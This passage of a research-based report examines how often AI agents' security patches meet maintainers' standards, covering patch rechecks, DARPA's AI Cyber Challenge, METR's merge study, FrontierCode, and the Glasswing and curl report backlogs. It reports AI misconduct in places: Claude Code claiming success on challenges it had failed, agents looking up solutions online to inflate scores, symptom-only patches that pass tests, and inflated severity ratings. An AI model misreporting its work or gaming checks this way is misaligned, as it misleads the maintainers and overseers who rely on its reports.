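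Codex, using the same model, produced patches that passed the trigger and the project's tests for 174 flaws, and 153 of those patches survived 12 hours of fuzzing. Wang and colleagues gave these 153 to graduate students with experience in vulnerability research. Three students judged each patch separately, after reproducing the crash and working out its cause. By majority vote, they found that 119 patches fixed the root cause, while the other 34, about a fifth, only treated a symptom.

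The experts also found differences that didn't show up in the automatic checks. Wang and colleagues' own agent, Kumushi, did almost exactly as well as Codex on those checks, with 152 surviving patches. But when the experts compared patches for the 144 flaws where both agents had a surviving one, without knowing which agent had written which, they preferred Kumushi's 68 times and Codex's 39 times, and called the rest equal. Kumushi also cost more, at about $4 per flaw against 86 cents for Codex.

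Earlier work at Google found a similar result for ordinary bugs. *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025) reports that an agent with 20 attempts per bug wrote a test-passing patch for 73% of machine-reported bugs, but manual inspection found a valid patch for 43% of all the machine-reported bugs.

People write bad security patches too. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated repair, cites an earlier finding that about 12% of security patches are defective, with 7% failing to fix the flaw fully and 5% introducing a new one. Agents fail much more often, although the methods differ too much for an exact comparison. A human reviewer in an ordinary project might also have accepted some of the agents' rejected patches.

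### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to encourage systems that find and patch flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real C and Java projects containing 63 known flaws, most of which the organizers had planted. A patch earned up to six points and an input that triggered a flaw earned up to two, because a patch saves developers more time. *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that the organizers also checked the submitted patches by hand after the contest.

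*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of the contest, reports each team's accuracy. The top two teams, Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, had 83.8% and 79.2% of their patches accepted. Shellphish had all of its patches accepted, probably in part because its system filtered them strictly before submission. Two other teams had only 31.7% and 23.3% accepted, mostly because their systems submitted bursts of invalid patches on one or two challenges.

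The systems also found 25 zero-days that nobody had planted. They provided evidence of a flaw for all 25 but patched only 12. This difference isn't a clean measure of skill, though it appears to support the claim that attack is easier. The systems usually began a patch only after they had found a trigger, and several crashed or ran short of time.

Because such failures made the scores hard to interpret, Zhang and colleagues ran two patching agents on the 63 flaws in the laboratory. One was an August 2025 version of Claude Code, and the other was MultiRetrieval, a simple agent from Team Atlanta. Both received the triggers and crash reports. Claude Code's patches passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but two experts found the patches for 20 of those flaws wrong. MultiRetrieval's patches passed for 57 flaws, and the experts rejected those for 26 of them.

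Some of the rejected patches cut off an infinite loop after a fixed number of iterations. One made an image library produce the wrong colors at edges, and another stopped a crash but introduced a memory leak. Claude Code's patches cost about $120 in model fees for the whole experiment, and checking them took a person-week.

A maintainer also cannot rely on the agent's own reports to tell which patches are good. In *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026), Claude Code had the highest success rate of the systems tested, but it reported success on every challenge, including two that it had failed. On one of these, it stopped before testing its patch against all the known triggers.

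### How many passing patches survived

The rechecks used different flaws, models and standards, but their results are fairly close.

| Agent | Study | Passed the usual check | Survived | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Shen and colleagues | 207 of 213 | 126 (61%) | More triggers, harmless inputs and project tests |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Le and colleagues | 101 of 112 | 68 (67%) | Developers' own tests |
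| Codex with GPT-5.2 | Wang and colleagues | 174 of 178 | 119 (68%) | Fuzzing, then expert review |
| Claude Code | Zhang and colleagues, on the DARPA flaws | 53 of 63 | 33 (62%) | Expert review |
| MultiRetrieval | Zhang and colleagues, on the DARPA flaws | 57 of 63 | 31 (54%) | Expert review |

Between 54% and 68% of the passing patches survived. PatchAgent isn't in the table because its patches went through only the fuzzing, which 83% of them survived.

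If these shares of passing patches were also sound in the 2025 benchmarks, SEC-bench's patch score of 34.0% would fall to roughly 18% to 23%, compared with 18.0% for proofs of concept. On BountyBench, the Codex agents' patch score of 90% would fall to between 49% and 61%, still above their exploit scores of 47.5% and 32.5%. Claude Code's 87.5% would fall to between 47% and 60%, about level with its 57.5% for exploits. The exploit scores need less correction because each exploit had to work on the flawed version and fail on the patched one.

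The correction is crude because the survival rates come from other flaws and mostly from newer models. The older models' patches may well have been worse, but BountyBench's grader ran more checks than some of the others, so more of its passing patches may have been sound. Still, much of the defensive lead on these tests probably came from the graders' low standard for patches. The remaining lead is for patches that experts or strict tests would accept but that no maintainer has reviewed.

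## What a maintainer asks beyond a passing test

A patch's author may never look at the code again after the merge, but the maintainer will get the complaints if the patch breaks something. Most of what maintainers ask for beyond a passing test falls under seven requirements.

### Seven requirements

The most basic requirement is that the patch removes the root cause. Many patches that pass tests don't, and a maintainer who merges one will have to fix the same flaw again. In the calendar library, the function that reads event titles may have the same missing check as a similar function that reads locations. The researcher's file never reaches the second function, so a patch can stop the crash and leave half the problem in place. Under the grading criteria in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a test of coding agents, a thorough agent given a task that mentions a bug in one place also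 fixes the same bug in a parallel place.

The patch also must not cause a regression. Users notice a broken feature immediately, whereas most of them will never face the attack that the patch prevents. Someone who lost a day's work to a bad security update will probably be slower to install the next one.

Compatibility includes behavior that nobody promised, because users come to depend on it. Suppose a popular calendar program has always listed titles as one character longer than they are, and the library has always read its files anyway. A patch that requires the listed length to match exactly would stop the attack but also shut out everyone who uses that program. The quirk may be undocumented, and the maintainer may know about it from a complaint six years ago.

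Project conventions cover how to name things, how to report errors and which existing functions to use. Code that ignores them may work, but the next reader has to figure out whether there is a reason for the difference. If the library already has a function for checking lengths, a patch that does its own check will also miss any later improvement to that function.

Many projects want a regression test along with the fix. Someone who later rewrites the code that reads titles may see no purpose in the length check and delete it. A test that opens the researcher's file would then fail, so they would notice the mistake.

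A patch's size matters because the reviewer has to understand every changed line. A one-line fix inside a 600-line cleanup takes far longer to review than the fix alone, makes mistakes easier to miss, and is harder to backport.

Finally, maintainers want a contributor who will answer questions about the patch. Some come up during review, such as why the contributor put the check in one function and not another. Others come months later, when a user reports odd behavior and the maintainer suspects the patch. If the contributor has disappeared, the maintainer has to work out the reasoning alone.

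### What a program can check

A program can check some part of nearly every requirement, but each also depends on things that somebody has to know.

| Requirement | What a program can check | What a person has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause removed | Whether the known trigger and its variants still cause a crash | What the code was supposed to do, and where else the mistake occurs |
| No regression | Whether the project's tests still pass | Which behavior has no test |
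| Compatibility | Whether the documented functions still accept the same inputs | Which undocumented behavior users rely on |
| Conventions | Formatting and simple style rules | Which designs the project prefers, and why |
| Regression test | Whether the new test fails on the old code and passes on the new | Whether the test covers the cause or just one input |
| Reviewable size | The number of changed lines and files | Whether each change is necessary |
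| Someone to answer | Whether the author has replied so far | Whether the author understands the patch and will still be around |

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to automate as much of this judgment as they could. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. For the original version, released in June 2026, maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write 150 tasks and the conditions under which they would merge a solution. The grader runs tests and the project's style checks, and limits which files an agent may change and by how much. It also runs the agent's new tests on the original code, where they should fail. To assess conventions and readability, a language model compares the change with criteria that the maintainer wrote.

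One example shows why tests can't cover conventions. The task, from a C++ project called jsonschema, was to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout the program. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the error output. For now, the user sees the same text either way. But if a maintainer later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer had made sending all warning text through the function a condition for merging, so the solution failed.

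Maintainers can write down much of what they know, but it is too much work for a volunteer to do for every flaw. Each FrontierCode task took more than 40 hours, although that includes several rounds of revision and writing sample solutions.

### METR's merge study

In March 2026 METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, compared an automatic grader's judgments with those of maintainers. It used SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents try to resolve 500 issues (mostly bug reports) from 12 open-source projects. Four active maintainers took part: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest.

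The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 issues. Five models wrote the code, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the reviewers who or what had written each pull request. They could accept it or ask for changes, and had to give their main reason if they asked for changes. For the main result, they reviewed only pull requests that had passed the grader, and METR counted the others as rejections. That seems fair, because in a side check of 27 issues METR found only one where the grader had rejected a good patch.

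Reviewers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR mixed in 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their grader scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the pull requests that pass the tests. However, the 68% comes from only 47 reviews, and METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty in it. If the true figure were between 58% and 78%, the adjusted gap would be between 18 and 29 points. The gap is probably real, but 24.2 is too precise an estimate of its size.

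The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn and 23 for Sphinx to 43 for pytest. Each project had only one or two reviewers, so these differences may reflect the reviewers as much as the projects.

METR sorted the reasons for rejection into three main groups. In some cases the patch didn't resolve the issue, despite passing the tests. In others it resolved the issue but broke other code. The rest had poor code quality, for example because the code was wordy or ignored the project's standards. The mix varied by model. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches hardly more often than those of its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures had shifted from failing the grader to poor code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

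METR also expressed the gap as the time a task would take a person. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of passing the grader on issues that take about 50 minutes, but it had an even chance of meeting the maintainers' standard only on issues that take about 8 minutes. These estimates are rough because most of the issues were of similar length. Weaker evidence suggests that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result depends on which models METR includes.

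METR's rejection rate for passing patches, roughly half, is close to the share that failed stricter checks in the security tests. Applying both discounts would count some bad patches twice, because many of METR's rejections were for patches that didn't work.

### The limits of METR's study

METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that agents are fundamentally unable to satisfy maintainers. Each model also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of 157 projects, where maintainers accepted 83.8% of the pull requests written with Claude Code and 91.0% of those written by people. The shares accepted without revision were 54.9% and 58.5%, so people often need more than one attempt too.

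Other features of the study make it less realistic, and they don't all bias the results the same way. The maintainers worked on old versions of their projects, where the usual automatic checks no longer ran. They might have recognized some of the human patches. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents by removing one of the seven requirements.

The study's largest limit is that it used ordinary issues rather than security flaws. The human patches averaged about 17 changed lines, so they were probably close in size to a typical security fix, but a reviewer is likely to be stricter when a mistake could let an attacker in. The newest model in the study is also now more than a year old.

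### Newer models on FrontierCode

FrontierCode comes closest to providing newer results, although its grader applies the maintainers' criteria and the maintainers don't review each solution themselves. In June 2026, Lu and colleagues reported that the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on its 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

Version 2.0 followed in October, with larger tasks, more conditions for merging and a new category for security patches. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%. Weaker models' scores fell further. Kimi K3, for example, dropped from 44.2% to 17.7%. The new criteria put more weight on thoroughness, which Cognition defines as meeting unstated requirements that an agent should be able to infer from the code.

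A solution that fails any essential condition gets zero, and one that meets them all can still lose points for things like readability. A score of 45.5% therefore means that at least 45.5% of the solutions met every essential condition, not that maintainers would merge 45.5% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of the earlier version, adds that a run also gets zero if the agent looked up the solution online. Such lookups have inflated some patching scores.

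The standard may be higher than that of real projects. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, often because closer review had found mistakes in the merged code. In one case, an automated audit found a vulnerability in it. The tasks are also bigger than most security fixes. Cognition keeps them secret, which prevents models from training on them but also stops outsiders from checking the grading. It gives no separate score for security patches. The results suggest that the best models of late 2026 can meet a maintainer's essential conditions about half the time or more on hard tasks, but still often miss unstated ones.

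### Why projects reject agents' fixes

Researchers have used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents on GitHub, to study what happens to a pull request in a busy project, which benchmarks can't show. The subset they usually study has 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 fairly popular projects and ends in the summer of 2025.

Acceptance depends heavily on the agent and the task. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports average acceptance rates of 83% for OpenAI's Codex and 45% for GitHub's Copilot. For most agents, projects accepted bug fixes less often than changes to documentation.

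In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) studied only bug fixes, written by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude. Projects closed 1,497 of 3,225 such fixes (46.4%) without merging them. To try to find out why, the team read the discussions of 306 randomly chosen rejected fixes.

| Reason for rejection | Fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|
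| No clear reason | 151 | 49.3% |
| No longer relevant, mostly through inactivity or because another fix replaced it | 76 | 24.8% |
| Wrong, incomplete or misdirected fix | 31 | 10.1% |
| Agent crashed, stopped responding or reached a usage limit | 26 | 8.5% |
| Failed the automatic checks or broke existing behavior | 22 | 7.2% |

Only 53 of the 306 rejections were clearly about the code. That is a third of the cases with a known reason, though the 151 unexplained ones may include many more bad patches. Another 53 fixes expired when the project's software closed them after a set period of inactivity. The records don't show whether the maintainer or the agent's user had lost interest.

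In 23 cases the agent had failed. One developer gave up on a fix because Devin had become unreachable, probably after its session died, which left no one to answer questions. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that pull requests succeeded when the agent responded to review comments and moved toward what the reviewers wanted.

Maintainers also spend time on fixes they reject. Rejected fixes received a median of one to 4.5 comments, depending on the reason for rejection, compared with two for merged fixes. Fixes rejected for being wrong had a median length of 103 lines, which someone had to read to find the problem.

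### Acceptance of security patches

Projects accept agents' security changes less often than agents' other changes. Siddiq and colleagues identified 1,293 security-related pull requests in AIDev and checked them by hand. Of the 1,130 that had been closed, projects merged 61.5%, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other pull requests. For people working on some of the same projects, the rates were 79.2% for security changes and 83.5% for others. Projects were therefore slightly less likely to merge security changes even when people wrote them, but the drop was almost four times as large for agents.

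Many of these changes added security features or updated other components. Those that fixed vulnerabilities had the lowest merge rate, 53.9%. This figure comes closest to measuring how often maintainers accept agents' vulnerability patches, but it can't be compared with an exploit score from a benchmark, because people chose which tasks to give the agents and the agents were those of 2025.

Size accounts for much of the difference in merge rates between agents' security changes and their other changes. Siddiq and colleagues used the length of the pull request's description as a rough measure of size. When the description had fewer than 70 words, projects merged about 86% of security changes, a slightly higher share than for other changes. With longer descriptions, they merged 53.4% of security changes and 60.2% of others. Three-quarters of the security changes had longer descriptions. The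 team didn't adjust for size when comparing agents with people, so some of that gap may also be due to size. An agent that submits a small, focused security fix may face little extra resistance.

*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower definition of security and found 675 pull requests in the same collection. Projects had merged 52.4%, closed 32.4% and left the rest open. Excluding the open ones, the merge rate is 61.8%, almost identical to the other team's figure. Since both teams used the same data, the agreement mainly shows that the result doesn't depend on how they defined a security change.

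They also classified the 219 rejections. Maintainers gave no explanation for 38.8%, and another 12.3% expired through inactivity. The most common technical reason was that the change introduced bugs or broke compatibility (10.5%), followed by poor design (5.9%), missing or failing tests (4.1%) and style (3.7%). Quality complaints are much less prominent here than in METR's study, perhaps because METR required its reviewers to give a reason, while a busy maintainer can reject a change without explaining why.

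Other things being equal, the odds of a merge were about half as high for agents' pull requests that included test code as for those that didn't. This is surprising because projects usually want tests. Rabbi and colleagues suggest that the agents' tests may have been noisy or unconvincing.

A merge doesn't prove that a patch is good, either. Rabbi and colleagues ran Semgrep, a scanner that looks for risky patterns in code, on every pull request. Their figures for each agent imply that about 14% of the merged changes introduced at least one new warning, compared with 13% of the rejected ones. Such scanners raise false alarms, but if reviewers had been catching these problems, the share should have been clearly higher among the rejected changes.

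### Trust in the contributor

A maintainer can't check everything, so the decision depends partly on who submitted the patch. Rabbi and colleagues found that a submitter's past record was one of the strongest predictors of a merge. The odds of a merge were about ten times as high for someone with a perfect record as for someone whose earlier pull requests had all failed. If the second person had a 30% chance of a merge, the first would have about 81%. Skill must explain part of this, since people who have written good patches tend to write more of them. First-time contributors also had better odds than others, so a bad record may hurt more than having none.

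Open hostility to AI seems rare. Maintainers gave distrust of AI-written code as the reason for only 1.8% of the rejections, though it could also explain some of those given without a reason. They do have grounds for caution, because overworked reviewers must also guard against deliberately malicious patches, as *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) points out.

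Much of what decides whether a pull request is merged doesn't appear in the pull request. Siddiq and colleagues trained several programs to predict rejection from the title and description. The most accurate was right 71% of the time, compared with about 62% for always guessing "merged". They attribute the rest to factors such as the reviewer's expertise, the project's norms and the trust between the people involved.

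Trust may also explain some of the high acceptance rates. Projects merged 86.6% of Codex's security changes, and half of these pull requests were closed within about four minutes, which is too fast for almost anyone to review a security fix. In many cases, the person who approved the change had probably asked Codex for it and looked at the code beforehand. If so, these merges are a poor guide to how a stranger's patch would fare.

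The data may miss some of the most successful patches for a similar reason. AIDev includes only pull requests that researchers can trace to an agent. A developer whom the project already trusts can have a model write a fix, correct it, and submit it under their own name. The maintainer can then question the developer and consider their track record, but the merge does not appear in the data as an agent's.

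## Reports and fixes in the public disclosure records

Project Glasswing provides the largest public record of what happens to flaws that a model finds in other people's software. Anthropic started it in April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partner organizations, which searched their own code. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outsiders can follow only the open-source work. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly patch what they find, and those fixes don't appear in Anthropic's public figures.

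Anthropic (2026) publishes the open-source figures on a dashboard. They show how many machine-found flaws ended in a fix that a maintainer accepted, and roughly how long the others have waited. They don't cover exploits, so they can't show directly that exploits are easier to produce than patches.

### From candidate to patch

By November 2, 2026, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate reports. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 valid. Maintainers of 680 projects had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 of the flaws.

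*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the totals from the dashboard's launch on May 22. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic* gives the number of reviews at that time, and *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity) separates the reports a person had validated from the rest.

| Stage | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate reports | 23,019 | 37,966 |
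| Reviewed by outside firms | about 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Sent to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Sent to maintainers without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, Anthropic had sent 63% of the reports straight to maintainers without the firms' review, and some maintainers ask for everything the model has found. Anthropic warns that these unreviewed reports may include false positives. The 5,087 reports therefore don't all come from the 6,009 valid findings, and dividing the first number by the second wouldn't give the share of valid findings that were reported.

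The firms have also confirmed 4,147 findings that maintainers haven't received (6,009 minus 1,862). Anthropic says that limited capacity has held up many of these reports. But not all of them need to be sent, since Anthropic counts a flaw as "valid" even if somebody else has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it.

Between May 22 and November 2, the models produced about 91 candidates a day and the firms reviewed about 27. Maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about three patches. As of November, roughly 28,000 candidates, three-quarters of the total, had not been reviewed by any firm or sent to maintainers by Anthropic. Nobody knows how many of those are real flaws. The firms' 94.2% rate of valid findings may not apply to them, because Anthropic gives the firms the most serious candidates first.

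### How the backlog grew

A backlog grows whenever reports arrive faster than fixes, even if each fix is quick. Suppose the maintainer of the calendar library receives three valid reports a week and has time to fix two. After a year, 52 reports are waiting, and the next one will wait 26 weeks, although each fix takes half a week. Somebody who saw only the report and fix dates might think the flaws were very hard to fix.

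In the 164 days between the two dashboards, Anthropic's totals rose by 3,491 reports and 532 patches. The number of unpatched reports rose from 1,499 to 4,458, an increase of 18 a day. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to patch them all, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The average number of unpatched reports per project rose much less, from 5.3 to 6.6, because Anthropic was reporting to more than twice as many projects.

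Reports also increased suddenly, which the average of 21 a day doesn't show. Anthropic keeps a public ledger with a coded fingerprint of each finding, so that anyone can later check that Anthropic hasn't altered the details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the late-August version. It listed 2,096 reported flaws that maintainers hadn't fixed and 202 that they had, or about 2,300 reports in all. The dashboard at that time showed 421 patches.

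| Update | Reports | Patches | Reports per day since last row | Patches per day since last row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | – | – |
| August 26 | about 2,300 | 421 | 7 | 3.4 |
| November 2 | 5,087 | 629 | 41 | 3.1 |

Reports came in almost six times as fast after August, while the number of patches a day hardly changed. Maintainers may already have been doing all they could. But patches always lag behind reports, so some of the response to the autumn's reports wouldn't have shown up by November. (If the August ledger was incomplete, the increase was also less steep than it looks.)

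This surge makes the comparison of reports with patches misleading. More than half of the reports that Anthropic counted in November were less than ten weeks old, so its usual 90-day deadline had not yet passed for them. Even if maintainers fixed every flaw exactly ten weeks after hearing of it, the dashboard would have shown only about 45% of the flaws as patched.

Still, recent reports can't explain the whole backlog. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports before May 22, all of which were at least 96 days old by August 26. Even if all 421 patches were for flaws in those reports, maintainers had fixed only 26% of them by then. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but this doesn't contradict the low share of fixes, because the average can only include flaws that somebody has fixed.

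### VulnCheck's criticism

Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. His harshest assessment of the project is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which VulnCheck published on November 9. He counts 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings. By his figures, findings rose by nearly 12,000 between September 8 and November 2, while fixes rose by 15. The ledger had 1,654 duplicates, nearly eight times the number of fixes, and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419 findings. He also reports that the project behind the data-transfer tool curl had decided that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

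Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the criticism. Cornelißen, who runs a German website about AI, compared VulnCheck's figures with the dashboard and found that the 217 and the 629 measure different things. Anthropic counts 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, and 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but the ledger probably lags because Anthropic waits some weeks after a patch before publishing a flaw's details.

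The two counts have differed since the launch, when the dashboard showed 97 patches and the ledger 27. In late August they showed 421 and 202. From then until November, the dashboard's count rose by 208 and the ledger's by 15. So fixes continued at about three a day, though VulnCheck suggests they nearly stopped. VulnCheck's own research also suggests that the ledger's total of 217 is too low. It found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the CVE list, the standard public catalog of vulnerabilities, though an entry doesn't always mean that a fix exists.

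Otherwise the ledger and the dashboard agree closely. According to Poireault's breakdown, the ledger contained 4,866 flaws that had been reported but not fixed, 217 that had been fixed, and 193 that Anthropic had not yet reported. The first two figures add up to 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's total. The fix rate depends heavily on which figures are used. VulnCheck's 217 fixes are 0.6% of all candidates, most of which no maintainer has seen, while 629 patches are 12% of the reports that maintainers received.

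The criticism of duplicates is stronger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company's reported total fell from October to November because it found that many reports repeated its other findings and stopped counting them. But maintainers had already received them. If Anthropic sent out all 1,654 duplicates since May, the true rate was about 31 reports a day instead of 21. A second report of the same flaw doesn't need a second patch, but somebody has to read it closely enough to recognize the duplicate.

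VulnCheck also doubts the 94.2% rate of valid findings because of the many duplicates and withdrawals. Cornelißen notes that the rate covers only the 6,376 findings that the firms reviewed, and that duplicates count as valid. The rate can therefore be accurate but of little use to a maintainer who wants to know how many reports call for a new security fix. Anthropic itself calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

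Claude also overstates how serious its findings are. Among the findings in the August ledger that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

### Forty-five reports to curl

VulnCheck's count of 19 rejections out of 34 reports was interim, because nine of the 34 were still awaiting a decision and other reports were not yet public. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) gives the final result for all 45 vulnerability reports that curl received on November 5, after signing up for Anthropic's free scanning service. Anthropic's analysis had rated one report medium and the rest low.

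The curl team confirmed five vulnerabilities, all of low severity. It classified 36 of the other findings as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The change suggested in the remaining report would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

The curl team decided that 40 of the 45 reports did not describe vulnerabilities, an even higher share than in VulnCheck's interim count, but 41 of the reports identified something that needed fixing. Stenberg considers the reports high-quality but thinks they classify bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. The team had also become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Thirteen days after the email arrived, the team had dealt with 30 of the 41 problems, so most of them can't have been very hard to fix.

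Stenberg estimated that fewer than 5% of reports to curl in 2025 were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) writes that AI-written reports are now typically accurate, if wordy, so ignoring them would leave curl's users exposed to real flaws.

In October, curl received about ten new reports a day for a while, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Stenberg spent most of that week sorting, answering and fixing them. The team then decided to handle low- and medium-severity reports in public and keep only the more serious ones private.

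The pressure eased in November. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026* mentions eight new reports that week, none of them a vulnerability. Public reports had also attracted volunteers, who picked out bugs and proposed fixes, often with help from AI. More than 200 people had contributed code to curl in 2026, a record for one year. Stenberg was spending more of his time reviewing their contributions, so the extra help shifted part of the work from writing fixes to reviewing them.

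On December 5, four days before a planned release, Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026* reported another 25 low-severity findings from Anthropic. The team postponed them all until after the release. For at least four days, an outside observer would count them as unfixed vulnerabilities, even though nobody had tried to fix them.

Anthropic's findings in curl are not all trivial, however. The curl project joined the scanning service because Anthropic had earlier reported a high-severity vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*.

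### Why flaws remain unfixed

A flaw on Anthropic's list may have no fix for several reasons, only some of which involve the difficulty of writing an acceptable patch.

| Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Nobody has told the maintainer | Roughly 28,000 candidates that no firm has reviewed, and up to 4,147 confirmed findings |
| The report is recent | About 2,800 of the 5,087 reports arrived after August 26 |
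| It repeats another finding | 1,654 duplicates, which Anthropic no longer counts as reports |
| It is minor or not a vulnerability | 40 of 45 reports at curl, though most of these were still bugs |
| It is hard to fix, or the maintainer has no time | No direct count |

Severity seems to strongly affect whether a reported flaw gets patched. In May, Anthropic estimated that 530 of its reports concerned high or critical flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 of them (14%). They had patched 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). Maintainers were fixing serious flaws at about seven times the rate of the rest, as they should when they can't fix everything. A backlog of mainly minor flaws is less dangerous than its size suggests. But 455 flaws that Anthropic considered serious were still open, many of them probably because the reports were so new.

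At most about 1,900 of the flaws that were unpatched in November came from reports older than ten weeks. Difficult fixes are most likely to show up in this group, but it must also include minor bugs, unnoticed duplicates, and unread reports. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 (71%) of all 5,087 reports. Some of the others may also have been patched, since Anthropic looks for fixes whether or not anyone has replied.

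Some direct evidence suggests that fixing is the obstacle. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Axios quotes an estimate from Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation that a report can take a maintainer two to eight hours. At that rate, curl's 45 reports would take 90 to 360 hours. Even a project with easy fixes would struggle to find that much time at short notice.

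Flaws can also leave the backlog because maintainers patch them before Anthropic reports them. Garrity found 18 such flaws in the August ledger. He expects this to happen more often as unreported findings age and other people find the same flaws.

Outsiders can't sort the open reports into these groups, because the ledger omits the project and the type of flaw until the disclosure window closes. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found the low number of patches strange and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Keeping the details of an open flaw secret is normal practice, but Anthropic could still publish how many reports maintainers have rejected, postponed or classified as ordinary bugs, which would settle much of the dispute with VulnCheck.

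### The Linux kernel

The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers and phones, receives reports from many sources. Willison (2026) quotes the kernel developer Willy Tarreau, who said the project's private security mailing list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. The rate rose to about ten a week as worthless AI-written reports arrived, and to five to ten a day by the spring of 2026. By then most reports were correct, so the team had to bring in more maintainers.

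The team also began to see duplicates every day, which had never happened before. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* reports that by May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds was calling the Linux security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable." He blamed people finding the same bugs with the same tools. Maintainers were spending their time sorting duplicates and pointing people to fixes merged weeks earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*.

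The kernel's developers have nevertheless fixed far more flaws than before. *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), a Russian news report, gives figures from the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman. Versions 6.9 to 6.19 fixed an average of about 500 flaws with CVE entries each. The number passed 1,000 with version 7.0 and 1,500 with version 7.2. A new version comes out every nine or ten weeks, so 1,500 fixes per version is more than 20 a day.

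These numbers exaggerate the danger, because almost any kernel bug fix can qualify for a CVE entry, as SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) explains in its coverage of the 432 entries published in two days in July. Still, unless the project changed how it assigns entries during the period, a threefold increase means that developers are fixing many more potential security problems. A large project can evidently speed up its repairs when reports increase, at least for a while.

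Maintainers sometimes fix bugs by deleting code. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, mentions that Kroah-Hartman removed a driver, a component that operates a piece of hardware, in response to AI-found bugs in it. A maintainer can legitimately delete a feature after deciding that it is no longer worth keeping, but an agent that deleted the feature to pass a test would have written a bad patch.

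The project has also changed its rules to save its maintainers' time. Under the version Rudra describes, which Torvalds merged shortly before December, newcomers must send one report and wait for someone to confirm that it is in good shape before sending more. The team expects answers to its questions within seven days and will probably drop a report if its author doesn't reply. People who use an agent to file many reports they don't understand will find these rules hard to meet.

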